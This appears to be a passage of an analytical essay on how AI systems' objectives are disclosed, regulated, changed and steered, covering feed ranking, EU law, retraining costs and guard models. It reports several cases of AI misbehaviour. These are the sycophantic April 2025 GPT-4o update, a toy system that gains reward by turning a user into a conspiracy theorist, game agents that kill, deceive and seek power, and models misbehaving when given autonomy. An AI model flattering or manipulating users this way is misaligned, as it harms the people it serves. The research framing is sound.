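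No outsider could have kept 2 million accounts on a different feed for years. But the company chose what to measure and whether to publish it, and its logs contained no answers to the questions about feelings and preferences that Milli and colleagues asked their 806 users. Outside research also partly depends on the company. Milli and colleagues collected the chronological tweets through Twitter's interface for researchers and developers. Narayanan reports that Twitter ended almost all research through that interface soon afterwards and had already dismissed its algorithmic transparency team.

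More recent field experiments change what people see and then measure the effect on them. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) did this without X's cooperation. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them up the feed for some volunteers and down for others. This in effect added a term for hostility to X's objective, positive for the first group and negative for the second. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became cooler by about as much.

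Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the ranked feed appeared to move their political opinions in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The researchers, Gauthier and colleagues, attribute this partly to accounts that users began following while the ranking was on. Earlier recommendations may therefore have influenced whom a user follows, which complicates every comparison with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues' audit would count tweets from accounts followed this way in its baseline, so it might understate the influence of ranking.

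These experiments also become outdated quickly. The two field experiments ran in 2023 and 2024, before X moved to its Grok-based ranker. They are still good evidence that a ranking can affect people, but they provide little evidence about the weights X published in August 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep a technical file, which under Annex IV must explain "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also describe the relevance of the different parameters, the main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind them. If these rules applied to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, its maker would have to record that it predicted cost, and presumably why it treated cost as a sign of need. The file might still omit how this choice affected Black patients if nobody at the company had noticed.

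The public has no right to see this file. National authorities can obtain it by making a reasoned request, and so can the bodies that certify certain products, but both must protect trade secrets. A person affected by a high-risk system can sometimes ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role in a decision, but the explanation need not include the objective.

The duty has not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

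Social media feeds are not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final law left them out. Annex XI of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document what a model is designed to optimise for. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the document. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

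It is unclear how much such a document would reveal about values. A developer could truthfully write that it trained the model to score highly on a reward model, which identifies the objective but leaves out the priorities that Christian and colleagues found by scoring words one at a time. To learn those priorities, a regulator would have to ask for the reward model itself or for tests of it.

### The Digital Services Act

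Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, but they do not have to give numbers. A platform could comply by explaining that it ranks replies above likes because replies show stronger interest, without disclosing whether a reply counts 2 or 27 times as much as a like.

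Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. The platform must give auditors the data they need and publish their report, although it may remove confidential information. Auditors check whether the platform has met its legal duties, so they may examine how it assessed the risks of its ranking without deciding whether the ranking's weights are good.

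Researchers studying these risks can also apply for access to internal data under Article 40. A national regulator vets the researchers and then orders the platform to provide the data. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, allow requests for data on recommendations and for the results of trials on users. An outsider would need these records to repeat something like Twitter's 2-million-account study. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

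In December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA. It fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and failing to give researchers access to public data. None of these violations concerned the ranking formula. In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender system, including the switch to a Grok-based one. The following month, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing the app's personalised recommendations and features such as infinite scrolling. TikTok can contest this finding, but it shows that the Commission is willing to challenge what a feed promotes as well as what a company discloses.

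### Reward Reports

Neither law specifies how a company should explain an objective clearly. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* offers a template in which designers describe the system's goal and the metric they use for it, the organisations and people involved, the details of the reward, the methods of evaluation, and a plan for maintaining the system. Designers also name oversight metrics, which they monitor but do not optimise. For example, the designers of a feed might optimise for replies and monitor the share of angry posts.

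A Reward Report is supposed to change along with the system. Designers decide in advance what would trigger an update, and they log each change and the reasons for it. X's disclosures lack such a log, so outsiders can see from the August code that the weight on a reply is 5, but not why it is no longer 13.5 or what X expected the change to do.

The main worked example in the Reward Reports proposal is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Shorter examples cover the game-playing program MuZero, film recommendations with the MovieLens dataset, and the Project Flow traffic-control simulation. The researchers who proposed the template wrote all of these themselves, using public information for systems that belonged to others. The examples show that the template can fit very different systems, but they don't test whether a company would fill it in candidly. Few organizations appear to have adopted the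 template, and no major platform is known to publish Reward Reports for its feed.

### Should auditors ignore objectives and test outcomes?

Some people think the effort to uncover objectives is misplaced, because a person who loses a place in a care programme, or sees a feed full of abuse, suffers from what the system does, whatever objective its designers gave it. X's history gives this view some support, since readers learned less about anger in the feed from three years of published code than from 806 volunteers with a browser extension. Narayanan likewise argues that a feed's effects depend on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, which nobody can understand from code alone.

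A rule about outcomes is also harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a rule requiring disclosure. A company can disclose its objective in vague terms, or list weights that reveal little because the ranking depends mostly on a trained predictor. If a regulator instead limits how much more abuse the ranked feed may contain than a chronological one, the company must meet that limit but can choose how. The regulator doesn't have to decide how many likes a reply should be worth, and the company can keep its formula secret.

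Auditors who measure a system's outcomes have to choose which ones to measure, and that choice involves the same kinds of values as choosing an objective. An audit that measures only anger will not detect that a feed makes people lonely. Comparing the feed with a chronological one is not neutral either, because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. The company may also learn which outcomes the auditor measures and improve only those. Knowing the objective can help an auditor decide what else to measure. For example, if the objective has no term for time spent offline, the auditor has a reason to test whether users are losing sleep.

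Outcomes also take time to appear, and some can't be undone. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's racial gap only after it had ranked patients. An auditor who knew beforehand that it predicted cost could have asked whether equally sick patients of different races cost the same, and might have found the gap before the hospital used the scores.

The practical difficulty with outcome tests is knowing when to repeat them. Milli and colleagues studied X's feed as it was in February 2023, and X has since replaced the predictor and changed the weight on replies. An outside auditor who can see such a change knows that the earlier results may no longer apply. If the company keeps its weights secret, the auditor may go on citing the old results.

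## What does it cost to change a system's values after deployment?

X changed one number in its formula so that a reply counts as much as 10 likes instead of 27. When a chatbot has learned to hedge from its raters, no single number controls the hedging, so a company that wants plainer answers has to retrain it.

Companies have several reasons to change a system's values. People discover errors, as when Obermeyer and colleagues found that a forecast of costs underestimated the needs of Black patients. Legislators pass new laws and public attitudes shift, so an answer that raters approved in 2022 may be illegal or offensive a few years later. Users' preferences also change, and the system may be partly responsible.

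Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that developers usually assume each person has one fixed set of preferences. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which converts him, or leave him alone, which restores his original views. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some, because Bob still judges by his original views. It gains 100 each consecutive time after that, because he now judges by his new ones. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step does best by converting him.

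The company could instead learn Bob's preferences once and keep them fixed. The system then leaves him alone if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best policy under those preferences is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Constantly updating a system's objective can therefore reward it for changing people, while not updating it can hold them to views they might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change, and found that each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing. Bob is a toy example and doesn't show how often real systems influence people, but the experiment with X's ranked feed suggests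 that they can shift users' politics.

### Three places where a value can sit

The effort needed to change a value depends on where it is stored. The value can be a weight in a formula outside any trained model, like w2 in the two-post example. It can also be in a reward model trained to score posts or answers, or in the parameters of the policy itself, as in a trained chatbot.

| Step | Weight in a formula | Reward model that ranks posts directly | Policy's parameters |
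|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the new priority | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Collect judgements | Optional | Needed | Needed |
| Retrain the reward model | – | Needed | Needed, except with DPO |
| Retrain the policy | – | – | Needed |
| Test everything again | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Redeploy | Edit a settings file | Replace the scoring network | Replace the whole model |

Changing the values of a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores requires all the steps in the last column, not just a new reward model.

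Deciding to make a change can take longer than all the other work. Facebook took about three years to stop counting angry reactions, although it only had to edit a number. Collecting judgements is also difficult, because a company's old comparisons still reflect the old priority. If the company wants less hedging, it can keep the comparisons in which raters chose the better arithmetic, but it has to find the ones in which they rewarded caution, and probably nobody labelled them.

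Developers also have to choose which model to start from. In the earlier example, raters preferred hedged answers by 3 to 1, and training with β at 1 raised the share of hedged answers from 20% to 43%. Suppose new raters prefer direct answers by 3 to 1. If the developers use the deployed policy as the reference model, the best new policy hedges 20% of the time, which only undoes the earlier training. If they use the same judgements but go back to the model from before that training, the best policy hedges only 8% of the time. They can do this only if somebody saved the earlier model.

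### What the steps cost

Open training reports give a rough idea of how much data and computing is involved. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models whose developers used between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs per model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter models on 16 to 32 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training neural networks, and the 32-billion-parameter models on 64 to 128. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a new preference-training method, used about 209,000 of these pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. One run took roughly 40 GPU-hours, or about five hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

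*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used DPO to tune two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters on 16 GPUs and one with 70 billion on 32. Each run took one to four hours, so the larger model needed at most 128 GPU-hours per run.

People's time is likely to cost far more than computing. Suppose a company collects 100,000 new comparisons, about as many as it took to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma in the experiments by Christian and colleagues. At an assumed $1 to $10 each, the comparisons would cost $100,000 to $1 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a run of 40 GPU-hours would cost $120, and a hundred trial runs would cost $12,000.

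These computing figures are for DPO on fairly small models. Training a policy on a reward model takes more computing because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, and the largest commercial models cost much more to train by any method. A company could save money by having a language model make the comparisons, but they would then reflect that model's priorities instead of people's.

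Training runs can also fail. The Olmo developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and found that beyond a certain point further tuning made their models worse. *Cultivating Pluralism* used a setting called β, which keeps a model closer to its earlier behaviour when raised. A β of 0.05 worked in every case but one. When the researchers trained the larger Llama to favour self-expression, one of the values social scientists use to compare cultures, it ended its answers by counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself, and they had to raise β to 0.2. How far they could safely move the model depended on which value they were teaching it.

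### One change moves other behaviour

A change can also affect behaviour that nobody thinks to check, which is harder to notice than endless counting. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this entanglement and name the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, the model may come to rely more or less on all the others. They say the same of training settings, data selection and almost any other adjustment. The paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how large these effects are.

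In a language model, changing one value is especially likely to change others because the same parameters help produce jokes, medical advice and refusals. Training a chatbot to hedge less about history might also make it less careful about drug doses. A company that changes one value therefore has to retest the others.

Editing a weight outside the model can have side effects too. If a feed gives replies more weight, people may write more posts that invite replies, and the company will later train its predictor on those posts. Sculley and colleagues warn that such feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually.

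Other systems may also depend on a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Suppose a hospital's finance department uses the care programme's risk scores to plan its budget. If the developers switch the algorithm from predicting cost to predicting illness, the care programme may improve while the budget becomes less accurate. Sculley and colleagues say that such hidden users can make any change, even an improvement, more expensive.

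Adding a correction on top of an old model can make later improvements harder, though it may look cheaper than retraining. If a chatbot flatters people, for example, the company could add a second model that makes its answers blunter. If the company later trains the flattery out of the chatbot, the second model will make its answers rude. Sculley and colleagues describe how layers of corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one of them makes the whole system worse. They suggest building corrections into the original model or paying for a separate model.

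### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers using several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

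Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives 0.8 to a frank answer and 0.6 to a flattering one, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with weight t, the frank answer scores 0.8 + 0.5t and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.9t, so the flattering answer scores higher when t is above 0.5. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, so an implicit value in the reward overrode an explicit one in the guidelines.

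OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. That response was weak evidence because the training had rewarded users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in a trial that measured approval.

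By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the earlier model. The rollback also removed other intended improvements, such as fresher data, which OpenAI still had to find a way to include without the sycophancy.

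OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It includes no experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up content with her unhealthy diet.

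### Do models drift back?

When a company changes a model's values, the change may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a fine-tuned model to its pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. The risk arises when the company updates the model or a customer adapts it. Answering questions doesn't cause this drift, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

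In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues divided a training set into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The losses were 0.159 and 0.202 in one comparison, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another. The two directions also used different texts, so the lower losses might only mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

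The second experiment is more relevant to changing values. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the first behaviour scored higher initially, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models (the range tested was 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

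Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset is a stiffer spring. If Δ is the change in how well the model fits a dataset after a small disturbance, their theory gives

(size of pretraining data) × Δ(pretraining) ≈ (size of fine-tuning data) × Δ(fine-tuning).

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the data follows a particular distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

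The second experiment trained models on the opposite behaviour, so some decline was bound to happen. But in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) also used general instruction data that had nothing to do with safety, and the models still became less safe. Models that the researchers had trained to misbehave, in turn, returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. Models seem to move back towards their original behaviour, whether it is better or worse.

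Huang and colleagues also predict that narrow training data makes the pull stronger. In a simplified version of their formula, the pull on the next token is

−p·Σaᵢ² + (1 − p)·Σbᵢ²,

where p is the probability that the finished answer will be acceptable, aᵢ is the probability of each possible next token among acceptable answers, and bᵢ is the same for unacceptable ones. A negative result means a pull towards unacceptable answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and unacceptable answers begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If acceptable answers always begin with the same token, the pull is −0.89. If they also begin with any of ten, it is only −0.08. In the experiments, models trained on safe answers from a fixed template became unsafe faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety.

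Earlier training can also leave a trace that behavioural tests don't detect. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour into a model, trained it out until the model's scores were about the same as at the start, and then trained it in again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. This was also true of bad behaviour, so a corrected model may pass every test, yet a few steps of malicious training could bring back the old fault.

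The models in these two studies had at most 13 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. Developers can also take precautions, such as using varied examples and repeating the values training after each update. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity to individual training examples and argues that the pull back is strongest for those whose target answers differ greatly from what the model would predict. This suggests that developers should screen new data for such examples.

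### Does retraining only produce another fixed object?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more fundamentally that updating a system's values only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The trap begins with what Spizzirri calls closure, when a specification of values stops changing in response to the process it governs. A reward model closes when its training ends, and each retraining produces another closed model.

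Spizzirri's argument combines three problems from philosophy. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale. Finally, a widely used system can change the world in ways that alter what its values mean. For example, a company may train an assistant to get consent before acting, defining consent as the user saying yes. If users come to trust the assistant over a long relationship, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and the old definition does not distinguish this from free consent. Spizzirri claims that the known remedies undermine one another. More data about choices doesn't help if the values behind them conflict, and keeping several objectives separate doesn't help if their meanings change.

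One way to keep a system's values current is to retrain it more often. If a company retrains once a year, the system's values are six months out of date on average. Monthly retraining would reduce this to about two weeks, at twelve times the cost. Spizzirri accepts that frequent retraining keeps a system more current, but says the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. On this view, even a system whose parameters change continuously is closed if its objective and concepts stay the same.

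A fixed target seems unlikely to matter if the delay in changing it is short enough. Laws also stay the same between amendments, which makes them easier to know and to challenge. Spizzirri agrees that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring, but worries that highly capable, autonomous systems will exploit the gap between their targets and people's values faster than developers can close it. The paper cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which models misbehaved when they had tools and more independence. The study shows that good behaviour in ordinary tests may not carry over to such settings, but it doesn't show that closed specifications caused the misbehaviour, because it had no open system for comparison.

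The claim about concepts also seems too strong, because people can supply new concepts when they retrain a system. A company could tell raters to mark down answers that exploit a user's trust to win consent, even if nobody had thought of the problem a year earlier. The company would have to notice the problem first, and some harm might occur in the meantime.

Spizzirri's alternative is an open specification, in which a system's values and concepts keep developing through its dealings with people. Such a system might learn from people it had already influenced, as in Bob's case, and an audit could be out of date within a week. Spizzirri acknowledges that the values might diverge from human ones, that someone might manipulate the process, and that the monitoring could itself become closed. The strongest objection, by Spizzirri's own account, is that "open specification" is a placeholder for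 a solution. Spizzirri says a closed system would refute the theory if it stayed aligned as it became more capable and autonomous and met new conditions, but doesn't specify how much of this would be enough. The argument gives companies a good reason to budget for repeated changes, but only a weak reason to give up fixed objectives that people can inspect.

### Who pays?

The company that owns a system pays for the comparisons, computing and tests, and decides whether a change is worth the money. Suppose a fault would cost $500,000 to correct, loses the company $100,000 in sales, and does $1 of harm to each of 5 million people. The correction would be worth about ten times its cost, but a company that counts only its own losses will not correct the fault.

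A fault can harm users until the company corrects it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the updated model's sycophancy included endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

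After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. This makes it easier for users to get a tone they like, but only within the options OpenAI offers. Customers who have built products on a model must also retest them whenever its behaviour changes, whether or not they wanted the change.

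An organisation that runs an open model can retrain it without anyone's permission. A small charity could probably afford $120 for computing but not $100,000 for comparisons, so it may have to keep many of the base model's values.

People affected by a system they don't use have even less power. Patients whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low had to wait until outside researchers found the fault and the manufacturer agreed to correct it.

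## Can values be kept apart from the model, so that they can be changed without retraining?

Retraining would matter less if people could edit a system's values separately. Several designs are meant to allow this in trained systems. We can compare them by asking four questions: can a person read the value, can someone change it without retraining, does the system's behaviour follow the change, and who can make the change? The formula that X published in August 2026 does well on the first three but badly on the fourth, because only X can edit it.

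### One policy for many weights

Developers usually fix the weights on several rewards before training, so the finished policy suits only that mixture. They can instead give the policy the weights as an input, along with the situation. They vary the weights throughout training and score each action with the current ones. An operator can later enter 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.8, and get different behaviour from the same network.

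*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy of this kind for a simulated firefighter with two values. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving lives above all else. The policy favours sending the firefighter into a burning building when proximity has more weight, and preparing the equipment first when professionalism does.

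A weighted sum can miss some compromises, whatever weights the operator chooses. Suppose a chatbot can give bad news in one of three styles, each scored for frankness and kindness. The blunt style scores 10 for frankness and 0 for kindness, the soothing style 0 and 10, and the tactful style 4 and 4. Neither of the other styles beats the tactful one on both scores, so it is on the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal options.

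| Weight on frankness | Weight on kindness | Blunt | Soothing | Tactful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The tactful style never wins, because the better of the other two always scores at least 5. On a graph of the two scores, the tactful style lies below the straight line from blunt to soothing, which passes through (5, 5). A front that dips like this is non-convex, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the failure to reach points in such dips a central limitation of weighted sums. If the tactful style earned 6 on both scores, it would win whenever the weight on frankness was between 0.4 and 0.6.

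The chatbot could score higher than tact on the company's averages by tossing a coin between blunt and soothing answers, which would average 5 on both scores. But each patient would get an answer with either no kindness or no frankness.

Other ways of combining scores can reach the compromise. If the ideal is 10 on both, the blunt and soothing styles each fall short by 10 on one score, while the tactful style falls short by only 6. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall therefore picks tact. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for policies that take preferences as input, found that a smoothed version of this rule worked better on non-convex fronts than weighted sums. It still had trouble when the front also had breaks, and on one problem the policy settled on a locally good solution and missed part of the front. The alternatives in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective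 Reinforcement Learning* looked promising in theory but had problems in training, such as very noisy estimates.

A weighted sum can't reach non-convex regions of the Pareto front, but this doesn't always matter in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can reach those regions, on the task of making a classifier less biased. The two fronts looked similar, although the weighted sum needed more settings to cover its front.

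A dial of this kind can also be misleading. In the chatbot example, raising the weight on frankness from 0 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the chatbot's style. *SURF* (2026) addresses this by choosing weights that spread the results evenly along the front.

### Merging trained models

A company can also postpone the choice of weights until after training. It trains one copy of a language model to be frank and another to be kind, then averages their parameters:

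θ = (1 − λ)·θ_frank + λ·θ_kind.

If a parameter is 0.2 in the frank copy and 0.6 in the kind one, a λ of 0.25 makes it 0.3 in the merged model. Merging takes no further training, so the company can produce a new mixture at any time. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) cites a version by Ramé and colleagues called "rewarded soups", and *SURF* lists such interpolation among the practical ways to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and style.

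A person can read λ, but it describes how the parameters are mixed, not how the model behaves. A neural network's output does not change in a straight line as its parameters change, so a model with λ at 0.25 need not be a quarter of the way from frank to kind. Every new setting produces a model that nobody has tested. The company can also mix only the values for which it has already trained a copy. If it later wants the chatbot to give briefer answers, it has to pay for another training run, though it can keep the first two copies.

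### Steering at inference time

Another approach adjusts a trained model's choices as it makes them, without changing the model itself. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games whose choices are labelled for behaviour such as deception, killing and seeking power. They trained agents only to earn points, and used ten of the games because training took several hours for each agent and game.

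Separately, they trained small classifiers on other games to predict whether an action involves a particular kind of harm. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. At inference time, the probability of taking action a is

π(a) = (1 − α)·P_game(a) + α·P_attribute(a),

where P_game comes from the trained agent and P_attribute favours actions that the classifier rates as less harmful. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the trained agent would kill him with probability 0.9, and the classifier's preferences give killing a probability of 0.1. With α at 0.5 the steered agent kills him half the time, and with α at 0.8 it does so 26% of the time.

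In the results, points are a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
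| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |

Steering with α at 0.5 cut violations by 62 points, but it also nearly halved the agent's score and left it about as harmful as an agent choosing at random. The agent trained with a penalty for harm had only slightly more violations and kept 93% of the score. In these games, steering avoided retraining but lowered the score much more than the penalty did.

The totals understate how much steering reduces the harm it targets, because each agent was steered away from only one kind of harm and the table averages over these agents. With α at 1, the score for killing fell from 162.21 to 50.41. But agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to killing in these games is often a milder wrong. α is easy to read, but its value doesn't show how many points the agent should give up to spare a life.

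### Written values, in training and afterwards

A written rule is easier to read than any of these numbers. But in Constitutional AI the principles take effect only through training, so editing one doesn't change the model until somebody retrains it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that instead classify messages using a written policy that the developer supplies at inference time (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A forum could give the model its rules on insults, change a sentence the next day, and get different verdicts without retraining. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such changes can take hours instead of weeks. The models only classify text, so a company could use one to block a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot would keep the values it had learned.

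According to Maginative, the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5, a much larger model, at 43.2%. These figures are hard to compare with accuracy on a single rule, since a test of several policies may require every verdict to be right. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models may be too slow or expensive to run on every message.

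The models also display their reasoning for each verdict, which should help people check how the models applied a rule. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the safety challenges observed, so the displayed reasoning is not a reliable record.

### Does the verdict change when the rule does?

*SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model, which checks content against rules, and tests whether such models apply the policy they are given or fall back on the categories they learned in training. Some test policies ban things that are normally allowed, and others allow things that are normally banned. The table shows how often three models gave the right verdict.

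| Model | Banned before and after | Newly banned | Allowed before and after | Newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 38% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 65% | 52% | 93% | 74% |
| SingGuard-slow | 76% | 57% | 92% | 72% |

All three did worse when the policy departed from the usual rules. SingGuard-slow caught the most newly banned content, but it also caught more of the content that had always been banned. Its accuracy fell by 19 points between the first two columns, compared with 14 and 13 for the others. Much of its advantage may therefore come from labeling more content unsafe in general, rather than from following the new rule more closely.

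*LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether models changed their verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to check content against policies, did so only 36% of the time, so in most of these cases deleting a rule did not stop the model from enforcing it.

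*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) proposes that a written policy barely shifts a model's expectations about what is unsafe because safety training has made them so firm. The paper predicts that a model will follow the policy better if it has to sort content into categories named 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe".

The wording of a policy can also affect a model's verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrote policies in ways that annotators certified as keeping the meaning, and some verdicts still changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive model to rewriting under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A company therefore has to test a model with the policy it will actually use, rather than rely on the model's general reputation for consistency.

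### Value statements for coding agents

Written values can also guide what a model produces. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put short value statements in the instructions of an agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent repeatedly rewrote a program to improve its score on a task. They ran the agent ten times for each value on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing Tetris, with 15 rounds of improvement per run.

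The statements came from a psychological theory that groups human values into two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. One control group got a sentence saying that the agent had no values, and another got irrelevant text about as long as the value statements. The table compares each group's final scores with those of the agents without values. The effect size is the chance that a run with the statement scores higher, minus the chance that it scores lower.

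| Statement | Effect size, all tasks | p |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | < 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

The programs differed as well as the scores. In a polygon-drawing task, all the openness agents adopted one of two newer search methods, while all the conservation agents kept the original column-based one. Openness led to longer and more complex programs. Language models that reviewed these programs rated them as harder to maintain on average, which a company would miss if it looked only at the scores.

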